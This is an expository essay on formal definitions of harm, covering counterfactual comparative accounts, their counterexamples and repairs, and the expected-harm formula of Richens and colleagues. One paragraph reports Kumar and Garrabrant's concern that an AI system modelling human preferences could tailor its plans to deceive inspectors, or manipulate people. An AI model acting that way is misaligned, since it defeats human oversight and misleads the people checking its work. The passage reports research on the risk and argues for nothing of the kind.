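# Formal definitions of harm and whether they need a measure of welfare

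## What a definition of harm must contain

To harm someone is, roughly, to make that person's life go worse. The idea matters a great deal in ethics and law. Doctors who take the Hippocratic oath promise to do no harm, and John Stuart Mill's liberalism allows society to restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) counted more than 25 references to harm in the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act. There is much less agreement on exactly what makes an act harmful. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg start from the thought, which many writers seem to share, that harming people involves adversely affecting their well-being, but "adversely affecting" is hard to define. Philosophers have proposed many definitions of harm and found counterexamples to most of them. Since 2022, computer scientists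 have written definitions as formulas, from which one could in principle compute whether an act harmed someone and by how much.

Most of these definitions are comparative. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins 2020), a textbook for health and social scientists, opens with a case that illustrates the comparison. A patient, Zeus, receives a new heart on 1 January and dies five days later. These events alone don't show whether the transplant harmed him, since he was gravely ill and might have died that week anyway. Hernán and Robins therefore add something nobody could really know, which is that Zeus would have been alive on the fifth day without the transplant. Given that, most people would agree that the transplant caused his death. A second patient, Hera, also receives a new heart on 1 January. She lives, and would have lived without it, so the transplant had no effect on her five-day survival.

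A comparative definition of harm thus contains a causal claim. It also contains a benchmark, because "without the transplant" is vague. Zeus might have had no treatment, a mechanical pump, or the same operation under a better surgeon, and he might have lived in one of these cases and died in another. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, would compare a medicine with a placebo, but a negligent medical decision with standard clinical policy. The benchmark is usually called the "default", and it may be either an action or a level of utility.

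A causal claim with a benchmark is still not a claim about harm. Let Y be 1 if Zeus dies within five days and 0 if he survives, and write Y(1) for his outcome with the transplant and Y(0) for his outcome without it. For Hernán and Robins, the transplant has a causal effect on Zeus if

Y(1) ≠ Y(0).

The sign in the middle of the formula has no direction, so a treatment that saves a patient satisfies it just as well as one that kills. To call the transplant's effect a harm, one has to add that death on the fifth day is worse for Zeus than survival. This ranking is easy to overlook because nobody would dispute it. But suppose that without the new heart Zeus would have spent those five days, and some weeks after them, dying in severe pain. The transplant has the same effect on his five-day survival, but reasonable people will disagree about whether it harmed him. The most widely discussed definition,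 the counterfactual comparative account, includes such a ranking. It says that an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been *better off* without it. Some philosophers drop the comparison and count an event as harmful if it causes a person to be in a bad state. Their definition doesn't need a benchmark, but "bad" still has to mean bad for that person.

### Welfare and the numbers that stand for it

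Philosophers use "welfare", or "well-being", to mean how well a person's life goes for that person. Welfare covers more than health, and it differs from moral value: a gift to charity may be morally good, but whether it was good for the giver is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Robert Nozick objected by imagining a machine that would give its user any experience the user liked, such as that of writing a great novel, without any of it really happening. He thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. Desire theorists hold that people do well to the extent that they get what they want. The simplest version of this view has trouble with the case of an angry boy who holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to spite his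 mother, so its defenders turn to desires about life as a whole, or to the desires people would have if they knew all the facts. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons other than pleasure or desire. Critics find this élitist, since such a list may include things that a person neither enjoys nor wants.

These disagreements carry over to any definition of harm that relies on the word "worse". Suppose someone connects a moderately contented man to Nozick's experience machine in his sleep, and he has a wonderful time. A hedonist has to say he gained, while a desire theorist will probably say he lost, because he wanted to write a novel and now never will. Some philosophers have argued that nobody can define harm without a substantive theory of well-being, and that moral philosophers should therefore give up the concept.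 De Villiers-Botha, in *Harm as negative prudential value*, rejects that advice and offers a non-comparative account meant to work without such a theory.

Formal definitions of harm replace "worse" with a comparison of numbers, a practice that comes from economics. Because pleasure and pain are hard to measure, economists began to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which people reveal by what they choose, and built "utility functions" out of those preferences. Writers on harm use the term more loosely, for any assignment of numbers to outcomes in which a higher number means better, whoever chose the numbers. A welfare function is a utility function meant to represent the welfare of the person affected. Beckers and colleagues normally use the affected person's own utility function, but if a parent refuses a child ice cream, they are willing to judge the harm by the parent's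 numbers. Those numbers may even be the better guide to the child's welfare. A person's own ranking may fail as a welfare function, as when the boy with the gun ranks pulling the trigger first at that moment.

Utility functions can also be ordinal, fixing only the order of the outcomes, or cardinal, fixing how far apart they lie as well. Suppose, using figures from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), that treatment A has equal chances of an outcome with utility 2 or 4, and treatment B has equal chances of an outcome with utility 0 or 5. A looks better, with an average of 3 against 2.5 for B. But if the utilities are only ordinal, anyone may replace the 5 with a 10, since the order of the four outcomes stays the same. B's average then rises to 5, and B looks better. Averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless, and a definition of harm that weighs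 risks or measures the size of a loss needs cardinal utility.

The usual way to measure welfare is to ask people about gambles. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok must count as 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If Amsterdam instead counts as 1 and Cardiff as 5, Bangkok counts as 4. On either scale, the loss from going to Bangkok instead of Cardiff is a third of the loss from going to Amsterdam instead of Bangkok, so the relative size of the losses does not depend on the scale. Neither scale allows a comparison between people, however. Two travellers may have the same preferences about every lottery even though the three cities range from terrible to wonderful for one of them and from bad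 to slightly less bad for the other. Adding up harms to several people, or saying which of two people suffered the greater harm, therefore requires a further assumption.

### Computing what would have happened

For the causal part of the definition, the standard tool is the structural causal model: a set of variables with equations that give the value of each in terms of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. In a cut-down version, with the igniter pressed and the meat in place, there are three variables, each running from 0 to 3: the gas level, the flame, and how well done the meat is. The equations are

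Flame = Gas level

Meat = Flame.

With the gas at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. To *intervene* on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding its own equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. To find out what would have happened with a low flame, we replace the first equation with Flame = 1 and solve again. The meat is now at 1, which means rare. The gas is still at 3, because an intervention on a variable changes its effects but not its causes. This calculation shows that the counterfactual "Had the flame been low, the meat would have been rare" is true in the model.

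Zeus's case also needs a variable for the unmeasured differences between patients. Let A be 1 if he receives the transplant and 0 if not, let Y be his death within five days as before, and let E be the kind of patient he is. With two treatments and two outcomes, there are four kinds of patient: those who die either way, those who survive either way, those who die only with the transplant, and those who die only without it. The equation for Y gives the outcome for each combination of A and E. Computing the counterfactual then takes three steps.

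1. Use what happened to narrow down E. Zeus had the transplant and died, so either he is a patient who dies either way or he is one who dies only with the transplant.
2. Replace the equation for A, which describes how the surgeons decide, with A = 0. Keep E as it is, since the question concerns the same man in the same condition.
3. Solve for Y. If Zeus dies either way, Y = 1 and the transplant made no difference. If he dies only with the transplant, Y = 0 and he would have lived.

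The extra information that Hernán and Robins supplied about Zeus amounts to knowledge of E. Without knowing E, we can give only a probability that Zeus would have lived without the transplant. If three in ten of the patients who die after a transplant would have lived without one, that probability is 0.3. This is called the probability of necessity.

A clinical trial generally cannot provide such figures, because nobody can observe the same unit both with and without the treatment. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A child who spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Flicking a light switch on and off shows both outcomes only if we assume that the circuit behaves the same way each time, and we can make no comparable assumption for a patient who has died. A trial can, however, estimate the average effect of a treatment.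 Researchers assign the treatment at random, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, and the difference between the groups' results estimates that average.

The average results of a trial can leave open how many patients a treatment harmed. Hernán and Robins describe a family of twenty, including Zeus, in which ten would die if all twenty had transplants. Suppose that ten would also die if none had one. The same ten might die in either case, so that the transplant kills nobody and saves nobody. Or the ten who die with the transplant might be the ten who would have lived without it, so that it kills ten people and saves the other ten. A trial in a large population made up of either kind of family would find 50% mortality in both groups. Averages do limit how much harm is possible. If only one patient in twenty dies after a transplant, the transplant cannot be killing more than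 one in twenty, and Richens and colleagues derive upper bounds on harm when the causal model is unknown. Within those limits, a claim about what the treatment did to a particular patient still depends on assumptions that cannot be tested in the trial.

### Whether welfare can be left out

Someone who is unsure about the causal part is unsure about a matter of fact. The ranking is harder, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what is good for Zeus. The central question about these definitions is therefore whether a usable definition of harm can avoid a welfare function for the people affected.

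People seldom need to settle this question among themselves, because a surgeon, for example, already knows that most patients want to live. A machine lacks this background knowledge unless somebody supplies it, which is why Beckers and colleagues think autonomous systems need a formal definition. There are also arguments for supplying as little of it as possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked whether one could build very capable AI systems that contain no model of human preferences. Their main argument was that people could check such a system's work more reliably. Suppose a system designs the transit network of a new city, and people inspect the plan. If the system has no model of what people approve of, a plan that looks good to them probably is good. With such a model, the plan might look good only because the system tailored it to the inspectors. They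 also worried about bugs, since a flipped sign does more damage in a system that pursues human values than in one that solves puzzles, and about manipulation, which is easier with an accurate model of human psychology.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to specify useful behaviour without a model of what people want. A rule against harm that needed no such model would remove part of the difficulty, since designers could set a narrow task and add the rule. If every workable definition of harm needs the model, adding the rule would bring back what designers were trying to leave out. With language models, there may already be little chance of leaving it out. Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system that learns from human text to be much more likely to form models of people than one that learns in an artificial world. Designers of such a system would still have to decide whether the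 rule against harm should draw on those models.

The claim that a definition of harm needs welfare can mean several things. The definition may need only some ranking of outcomes, given by a utility function from any source. It may need a ranking that is true to the affected person's good, so that wrong numbers produce wrong verdicts. Or the machine applying the definition may need to model people's preferences. A definition can need the ranking without needing the preference model. For example, Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, because it would otherwise hit a stationary car. They set the driver's utility at 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the injury at the fence and 0 for the worse injury in a collision. An engineer could type those three numbers into the software, and the car would then have a ranking, very probably one true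 to the driver's good, without any model of what the driver wants. A system could also predict people's approval in great detail and still misjudge what is good for them.

The engineer can safely use these three numbers because nearly everyone would rank those outcomes the same way. No such table exists for patients who must choose between a longer life in pain and a shorter one without it. For them, the engineer would have to decide what is good for each patient, or build a system that tries to find out.

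## Harm as being worse off than one would have been

According to the counterfactual comparative account, as stated in *Harm* (Hanna 2015), an event e is overall harmful for a person S if and only if S is better off in the closest possible world where e does not occur than S is as a result of e. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone, and the closest one without e is the one most like the actual world. If a bus hits Robin and breaks his leg, the closest world without the accident is presumably one where the bus drives past and he walks home. He is better off there, so the accident harmed him.

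Write W(e) for the person's lifetime welfare in the closest world where e occurs, and W(not e) for the same person's lifetime welfare in the closest world where it doesn't. Then e harms the person if and only if

W(not e) > W(e).

The version in *Does Abortion Harm the Fetus* also covers the size of the harm, which is the difference

W(not e) − W(e).

The inequality needs only ordinal utility, but the difference needs cardinal utility.

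Justin Klocksiem, Neil Feit and David Boonin have all defended the account. Ben Bradley defended it in a 2009 book but argued against it in a 2012 paper. The account uses an older distinction between what is harmful in itself, such as pain, and what is harmful because of what it leads to, such as a bus accident. Bradley traces this distinction to Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), as de Villiers-Botha notes in *Harm* (2018). The account concerns the second sort of harm and leaves the question of what is bad in itself to a theory of welfare. Counterfactual accounts were still dominant in July 2026, according to Adam Wingårdh's abstract in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026).

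The word "overall" in Hanna's formula matters. A life-saving operation harms the patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits her on the whole. Philosophers call harm in some respect "pro tanto" harm. On a list that Hanna takes over from Bradley, an event is pro tanto harmful for someone if it is bad in itself for that person, brings about something that is, or prevents something good. An event is overall harmful if

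badness brought about + goodness prevented > goodness brought about + badness prevented,

where the event itself counts among the things it brings about. Moving two terms across gives

goodness prevented − badness prevented > goodness brought about − badness brought about.

The left side is the net welfare the person would have had otherwise, and the right side is the net welfare the person got. Tallying the respects is therefore equivalent to comparing the two lives, as long as "brings about" and "prevents" are defined by what would otherwise have happened.

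The best argument for the account is that it explains why death is a harm. Most philosophers deny that being dead is bad in itself. If they are right, a definition that counts only states bad in themselves as harms implies that a painless killing is normally harmless. The counterfactual account instead compares the life that ended with the longer life the victim would have had. It also makes sense of why some deaths are worse than others, since, other things equal, someone who would have had forty more good years loses more than someone who would have had one. The same reasoning applies to other deprivations. A thief who steals the medicine that would have saved a patient harms the patient merely by keeping something good away.

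Comparing the person's condition before and after the event would miss some of these cases. Johansson and Risberg describe a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up as well off as he was before the drug, but the counterfactual account counts this as harm because he would have recovered fully without it. The account also applies to earthquakes and falling boulders as well as to acts. It seems to work with any theory of welfare, since hedonists and desire theorists can put their own figures for W into the same formula.

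### Too little harm and too much

Bradley's first counterexample illustrates the problem of preemption. Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. If neither had happened, he would have had thirty more good years. Without the heart attack he would have died a moment later, so W(not e) and W(e) are practically equal, and on this account the heart attack did not harm him. If the cannonball then strikes his body, it doesn't harm him either, since he is already dead. The account therefore implies that neither event harmed him, even though he lost thirty good years because of them.

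In the other case, Batman buys golf clubs as a present for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been happier if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed Robin. Bradley finds this implausible, because merely failing to benefit someone isn't harming them.

Hanna defends the account in both cases. He argues that the heart attack is pro tanto harmful but not overall harmful, and that this fits what Batman himself should care about. If Batman knew he was about to die either way, he would have little reason to care which event killed him, unless one hurt more. Bradley grants that this has some plausibility. But the most obvious thing wrong with the heart attack is that it kills Batman, and the list of pro tanto harms leaves this out, because the heart attack deprives him of nothing good that the cannonball would have left him. Hanna has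 to add to the list any event in a group that together causes harm. De Villiers-Botha raises a different problem. It is natural to weigh the surgeon's incision against the patient's recovery because the incision is a means to it, but Batman's heart attack is not a means to any such benefit, and he still dies.

A case from Alastair Norcross makes the problem worse. In it, Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Knight has been taking anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. In the closest world without the choking, Phil loses his limbs, so the account implies that the choking benefited him. Bradley objects that, on this account, an attacker could make his assaults count as benefits by becoming the kind of person who would otherwise do something much worse.

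### Repairs to the comparison

Klocksiem tries to defend the account against the golf clubs example by examining more closely what would have happened. In his own example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. If Archie's generous intention was shaky, he would probably have kept the hat anyway, and Jughead still gets no hat in the closest world where Archie doesn't change his mind at that moment. Archie's decision then makes no difference to Jughead and so doesn't harm him. If something had to intervene to stop the gift, a world where Jughead gets the hat was close, and we are more inclined to say that he was harmed.

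Hanna observes that the result then depends on Archie's reasons. Selfish second thoughts suggest that he never firmly intended to give Jughead the hat. But suppose a pretentious fashion critic mocks the hat, and Archie starts to worry that Jughead won't like it. Without the critic's influence he might well have handed it over, so the account implies that his change of mind harmed Jughead. The Joker has the same role as the critic in the story of the golf clubs, so Klocksiem's point doesn't remove Bradley's result. Hanna thinks the result is correct. The Joker harmed Robin by depriving him of the clubs, but he did so only by changing Batman's mind. That change had exactly the same effect on Robin, so it harmed him too, though only a little. Readers who find the loss too trivial to count as harm can require a minimum loss, which again needs cardinal utility.

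De Villiers-Botha replies that the Joker is irrelevant. If Batman changes his mind unprompted, Hanna's argument no longer applies, but the account still implies that he harmed Robin. She also objects to Hanna's suggestion that a mere non-occurrence may not be an event, and so may not be a harm. If Batman comes across Robin drowning and never thinks of helping, Hanna's suggestion implies that he does no harm. A more considerate Batman, who thought about helping and decided against it, might do harm, so the definition favours people who never think of others.

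Hanna accepts the result, but it is hardest to accept in a variant from Johansson and Risberg. Batman has two sets of golf clubs, one excellent and one very good. He gives Robin the very good set, but would otherwise have given him the excellent one. Robin would then have been better off, so the account implies that the gift harmed him. Klocksiem's test does not avoid this implication, because the case stipulates that the closest alternative is the one in which Robin gets the excellent set. Requiring a minimum loss for harm avoids it only if the difference between the sets is small.

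Hanna proposes a separate rule for Knight's case. A free act is overall harmful if the person would have been better off in the closest world where the agent doesn't freely perform an act *of that type*, and the agent's fundamental intention determines the type. Knight meant above all to hurt Phil, and he restrained himself only in how he did it. We should therefore compare the choking with a world in which he doesn't try to hurt Phil at all, where Phil is better off. De Villiers-Botha answers with a version that has no attacker. The philosopher trips over a book and permanently damages her windpipe, but would otherwise have fallen victim to a runaway lawnmower. No free act injured her, so Hanna's rule doesn't apply, and the original account implies that the fall was overall good for her. Someone who thinks the choking was an overall harm will probably think the fall was too, but Knight's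 intentions can't explain that judgment about the fall.

Feit leaves the definition as it is for single events and extends it to several events together. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot made him worse off than he would have been without it, but both together did. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, start from a simple version of the idea. A group of events harms someone if and only if

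1. the person would have been better off had none of the events in the group occurred, and
2. no smaller group within it meets the first condition.

The second condition excludes irrelevant events. The two shots and the song of a distant blackbird don't together harm the man, because the shots alone meet the first condition. In Batman's case, the heart attack and the firing of the cannonball together deprived him of thirty years.

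If three people shoot and any two of the shots would be fatal, each pair of shots meets both conditions, but the three together fail the second. Feit thinks all three together harm the victim, so he broadens the rule somewhat to count any combination of harmful groups as harmful too. Carlson and colleagues show that this rule can make the same pair of events both overall harmful and overall beneficial for one person, which they take to be impossible. A man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers, and he would have taken each whether or not he took the other. Either alone would have cured him, but the two together also give him mild heartburn. His welfare is −10 with the headache, 0 with one pill and −2 with both. If he had skipped just one pill, he would have been at 0 instead of −2, so taking each pill harmed him, and by Feit's rule, taking both harmed him. But if he had skipped both,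 he would have been at −10, so by the matching definition of benefit, taking both benefited him.

Going back to the two simple conditions would remove the contradiction but lose the verdict about the three shooters. The more basic difficulty would remain. Most people think that each of the two gunmen harmed the man, but appealing to groups implies only that they harmed him together. In Knight's case there is no group, because the dismemberment never happened. Hanna notes that Feit's account still implies that the choking benefited Phil.

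Another solution is to call an event harmful only relative to an alternative. In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott (2015) holds that harm occurs when something causes a person to be worse off, and draws on recent work on causation to make this claim relative to a contrast. In the form that Johansson and Risberg discuss, an event e *rather than* another event e\* harms a person if it causes one outcome rather than another, and the person is worse off with the first outcome than with the second. Choking Phil rather than leaving him alone harmed him, but choking him rather than dismembering him benefited him. Giving Robin the very good clubs rather than none benefited him, but giving him those rather than the excellent ones harmed him. The heart attack is a harder case, because Batman would still have died of the cannonball if his heart had been healthy. For the heart attack to count as harmful,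 the contrast would have to remove the cannonball as well.

Johansson and Risberg object that some choices of outcome produce absurd results. Suppose the excellent set consists of two clubs and the very good set of one. Giving Robin the single club rather than nothing causes him to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number, since zero is even. Suppose also that the closest world where he owns an even number is the one where he gets the excellent set. He is better off in that world, so the definition implies that giving him one club rather than none harmed him. A contrastivist could probably avoid this result by allowing only levels of welfare as outcomes. A harder objection to answer is that a contrastive definition doesn't determine whether an act is harmful until someone picks the contrast. Norcross, who lets the context of a conversation pick it, accepts that harm then has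 no fundamental role in ethical theory. Johansson and Risberg find that hard to square with harm's moral importance. An agent can't do an act relative to one contrast and refrain from it relative to another.

The most elaborate recent repair uses facts about welfare to choose the comparison. In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme holds that an important question in any choice is whether the person's life will be close enough to the best available to be worth wanting. Thieme applies a four-step method to a case like Knight's, in which Jill punches Jack, a rising film star, and ruins his career. If she hadn't punched him, she would have shot him dead, although she could have left him alone.

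1. List the outcomes open to the agent: Jack punched, Jack shot, Jack left alone.
2. Divide them at the level of welfare above which they resemble the best outcome more than the worst. Thieme judges that the life of the punched Jack resembles that of the murdered Jack more, so only the world where Jill leaves him alone falls on the upper side.
3. Describe the agent's options to match: leaving Jack alone, or attacking him by punching or shooting.
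4. Apply the counterfactual account to these two options. Jack would have been better off had Jill not attacked him, so attacking him was a harm. To punch him is to attack him, so the punch was a harm too.

The method also gives the right answer about the very good golf clubs, provided that having them is more like having the excellent ones than like having none. It does worse than the account it replaces in the original golf clubs case. If Batman can only give the clubs or keep them, the method always puts the two outcomes on opposite sides of the line, so it counts keeping them as harming Robin even if Batman never thought of giving them away. Thieme deals only with acts and leaves other events, such as the heart attack, for later work.

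Another difficulty is that the dividing line depends on the worst thing the agent could do. Suppose Jack's lifetime welfare is 100 if Jill leaves him alone, 40 if she punches him and 20 if she shoots him dead. The punch is then much nearer the bottom of the scale than the top. Now suppose Jill could also have tortured him for decades, which would have reduced his lifetime welfare to −200. The midpoint drops from 60 to −50, so the punch and the shooting both count as benefits, even though Jill would never have tortured him. Thieme could resist this result, since for him the resemblance between two lives also depends on how welfare rises and falls over time. But the verdict would then depend on a judgement about resemblance for which there is no formula.

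Johansson and Risberg have argued against several repairs. They illustrate the problem with a simpler case. The Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but would otherwise have sprayed both eyes. Feit's idea applies to groups of events, so it doesn't help here, because no second event helped to cause the injury. Calling the spraying a pro tanto harm doesn't help either, if that means that Batman would have been better off in some respect without it, because he wouldn't have been. We can call it pro tanto harmful because it *caused* pain in one eye, as Bradley's list allows, but that adds a causal test which doesn't follow from the counterfactual comparison. In another reply, *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg reject a proposal by Daniel Immerman because they think it fails when an agent does several things at once.

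Their case against the repairs is strong, but it rests on intuitions about odd situations, and Wingårdh thinks that objections of this kind have limited force. However, preemption can also occur in ordinary situations. Whenever a second driver, virus or creditor would have done what the first one did if the first had not, the simple comparison implies that the first did no harm. Beckers and colleagues respond by replacing the but-for test with a broader notion of actual cause.

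### Whether to do without the concept

Bradley draws a more drastic conclusion. Since every simple account of harm he considers fails, he thinks that the notion is a jumble and that moral theory should let it "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. He adds that people tend to call an act harmful when they think it wrong, which confuses their judgements about cases.

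Johansson and Risberg reply that this last point works against Bradley. If moral disapproval distorts our judgements about harm, a defender of a simple definition can dismiss some of the counterexamples as products of that distortion. They also argue that their starting thought, that to harm people just is to affect their well-being adversely, is itself a simple account. The Joker's tear gas affects well-being adversely, and the gift of the very good golf clubs doesn't. In Bradley's own case, where Batman keeps the clubs, they find it unclear whether the decision affects Robin's well-being adversely, and equally unclear whether it harms him. However, they offer no analysis of "adversely affect" and suspect that there may be no single one, so even if their definition is true, nobody could compute anything from it.

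Welfare would remain part of ethics under Bradley's proposal. According to Johansson and Risberg, he doesn't deny that we have reasons to avoid the things we now call harms, but he thinks we should state those reasons in other words. We could say that the choking caused Phil pain, that he would have been better off if Knight had left him alone, and that he would have been worse off if Knight had dismembered him. These three statements cover everything at issue in the dispute about the word "harm", and each concerns what is good or bad for Phil. Bradley also regards claims about what is harmful in itself as claims about well-being. Under his proposal, we no longer need to choose one comparison and call its result "the harm", but making the comparisons still requires a ranking of Phil's possible lives.

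### What welfare contributes

Supporters of the account praise it for working with any theory of well-being. De Villiers-Botha argues that it is not really neutral about welfare, and that the golf clubs and heart attack cases cause trouble for the same reason. We judge whether someone has been harmed by how well or badly off they are, but the account's verdict depends only on the difference between that and how well off they would have been.

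She supports this by changing the golf case. Suppose that Robin suffers from clinical depression, his psychiatrist has recommended golf, and he can't afford clubs. It now seems more plausible that Batman harms him by keeping them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs in both versions, but he needs them more in this one. In Bradley's version we assume that Robin is doing well enough and that the clubs matter little. In cases of preemption, by contrast, what happens to the victim matters a lot. A crushed windpipe is bad for a person on just about any theory of well-being, and no less bad if a lawnmower was on its way.

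This is good evidence that people consider levels of welfare as well as differences, but weaker evidence against neutrality. Hedonists and desire theorists can both say how badly off the depressed Robin is, so a formula that took account of his level could still leave the choice between their theories open. De Villiers-Botha's argument does show that anyone applying the formula has to make that choice. Hanna unintentionally provides an example when he suggests that readers who deny that the Joker harmed Robin can adopt a theory of well-being on which golf clubs make no difference to how well Robin's life goes. Adopting that theory changes the verdict without changing the formula, which is itself neutral between theories of well-being.

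Even the correct theory of welfare would not be enough, however. In an article of 2021, which they defend in a later reply to Feit, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argued against every account on which harm depends only on how well off people would be with and without each event. One of their examples is a board with four buttons. Suppose that pressing them would leave you at these levels of welfare:

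| Button | Your welfare | If you had not pressed it | Verdict of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | 9 | you would have pressed B1, for 10 | harm |
| B3 | −9 | you would have pressed B4, for −10 | benefit |

The account implies that pressing B2 would harm you and pressing B3 would benefit you, although B2 would leave you far better off than B3 would. Carlson and colleagues think no acceptable definition can have this result, because if one act would leave you much better off than another, the first would harm you only if the second would too.

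Feit accepts the result and tries to make it less surprising. He suggests that pressing B2 belongs to a group of events that together benefit you. Carlson and colleagues doubt that such a group always exists. Suppose you would choose between B1 and B2 only because those buttons are on the left and you prefer to use your left hand. Without that preference, you would have pressed B3 or B4. The preference then benefits you by itself, and the condition that excluded the blackbird also excludes pressing B2 from the group.

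A case from Johansson and Risberg shows more directly why levels of welfare alone can't determine what harms someone. Robin is in intense pain, and an all-knowing being therefore believes that he is. If the being had lacked this belief, that would have been because Robin wasn't in pain. So if Robin's welfare is −10 with the pain and 0 without it, it is also −10 with the belief and 0 without it. Obviously the pain is bad for Robin and the belief does nothing to him, but a formula that uses only these two numbers must treat the pain and the belief alike.

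To tell them apart, we need to know that the pain causes the belief and not the other way round. A structural causal model contains that information. If we intervene in the model to remove the belief, Robin is still in pain, so the belief made no difference to him. Feit makes a related objection to Carlson and colleagues' argument, which he thinks relies on changing the past to fit a different present. They reply that some such changes are unavoidable, because if we imagine that someone had acted differently but hold all her intentions and decisions fixed, most of the alternatives become accidental movements.

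The result shows that welfare is insufficient, since two events can have the same welfare levels when only one is a harm. Welfare would be unnecessary only if the other facts settled the question without it, and in many cases they don't. De Villiers-Botha imagines a Batman who was in agony before his heart attack and wanted to die. The cause of death and what would have happened otherwise are the same as in the original case, but it is plausible that this death didn't harm him, because the value of his remaining life, and nothing else, has changed. Distinguishing the two deaths requires knowing how good that life would have been for him, as well as the causal facts.

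A causal model does not by itself determine which alternative an action should be compared with. In a model of the four buttons, a single variable records which button you press, and its possible values are B1, B2, B3 and B4. Since "not B2" is not one of these values, we have to specify which button you would have pressed instead before we can use the model to work out how you would have fared without pressing B2.

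## Harm as expected loss against a default action

Richens and colleagues avoid the problem of the four buttons by asking for the alternative at the outset. They translate the counterfactual comparative account into a formula, and anyone who applies it must first supply a structural causal model, a utility function and a default action. If we already know how the action turned out, the harm it did is

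h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that might have followed the default action. The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the action that the agent took, and ā is the default action.
- x is the context, meaning relevant facts that the action can't affect, such as a patient's medical history.
- y is the actual outcome.
- Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have had. P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that it would have been y′, given what actually happened.
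- U is the utility of an action and its outcome in that context.
- max{0, …} is the loss if the default would have turned out better, and zero if it wouldn't.

The probability comes from the three-step calculation used earlier for Zeus. In his case, the default is no transplant, and U is 1 for survival and 0 for death. If the chance that he would have lived without the transplant is again 0.3, the harm to him is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The formula for benefit, b, is the same with the two utilities swapped. To find an action's expected harm, E[h], before taking it, we average h over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

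U represents the preferences of the person affected by the action, whom Richens and colleagues call the user. The agent may have a different goal, and its action can be harmful by this definition even if the agent knows nothing about the user's preferences. But an agent that is supposed to avoid harm by calculating h needs U or a substitute for it. Because U represents preferences, taking the gun away from the boy who wants at this moment to pull the trigger would count as harming him.

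The formula averages differences in utility, so U has to be cardinal. Its zero point doesn't matter, since adding a constant to every utility leaves h unchanged. The formula also doesn't require anyone to say which states are bad in themselves. Richens and colleagues give the example of a lottery winner who loses half the prize to a thief. Having half the prize isn't bad, but the theft still harmed the winner. The formula counts the theft as harm because it uses only the difference in utility.

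### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues introduce the definition with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, who live or die as they would have untreated. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Half of the 40% whom treatment 1 doesn't help survive anyway, so its overall survival rate is 60% + 20% = 80%, the same as treatment 2's. Survival rates alone therefore give no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues say that doctors nevertheless favour treatment 1, because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it.

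The harm calculation uses three traits that occur independently among patients. Half of patients are robust and will recover untreated, two in five are resistant to treatment 1, and one in five is allergic to treatment 2. A patient given treatment 1 dies only if resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient given treatment 2 dies if allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. With survival worth 1, death worth 0 and no treatment as the default, expected harm is the probability that a patient dies with the treatment but would have lived without it. Patients who die with treatment 1 are not robust and would have died without it, so its expected harm is 0. Patients who die with treatment 2 would have lived without it if they are robust, so its expected harm is the probability of being both robust and allergic, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

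| | Survive | Would have died untreated, but live (benefit) | Would have lived untreated, but die (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. If every allergic patient were robust, the harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be 0. Survival rates would be the same in all three cases, so a trial could not distinguish them.

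The example also involves preemption. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of patients, but half of those it kills would have died of the disease anyway, and this definition counts no harm to them. Someone who thinks that a fatal injection harms a dying man will find the resulting expected harm of 0.1 too low. Beckers and colleagues, who use a broader notion of cause and a default level of utility, calculate 0.16 and 0.20 for the same two treatments.

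### Trading harm against benefit

In the table, benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which is also the difference between 80% and 50% survival. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds:

E[b] − E[h] = E[U | a] − E[U | ā].

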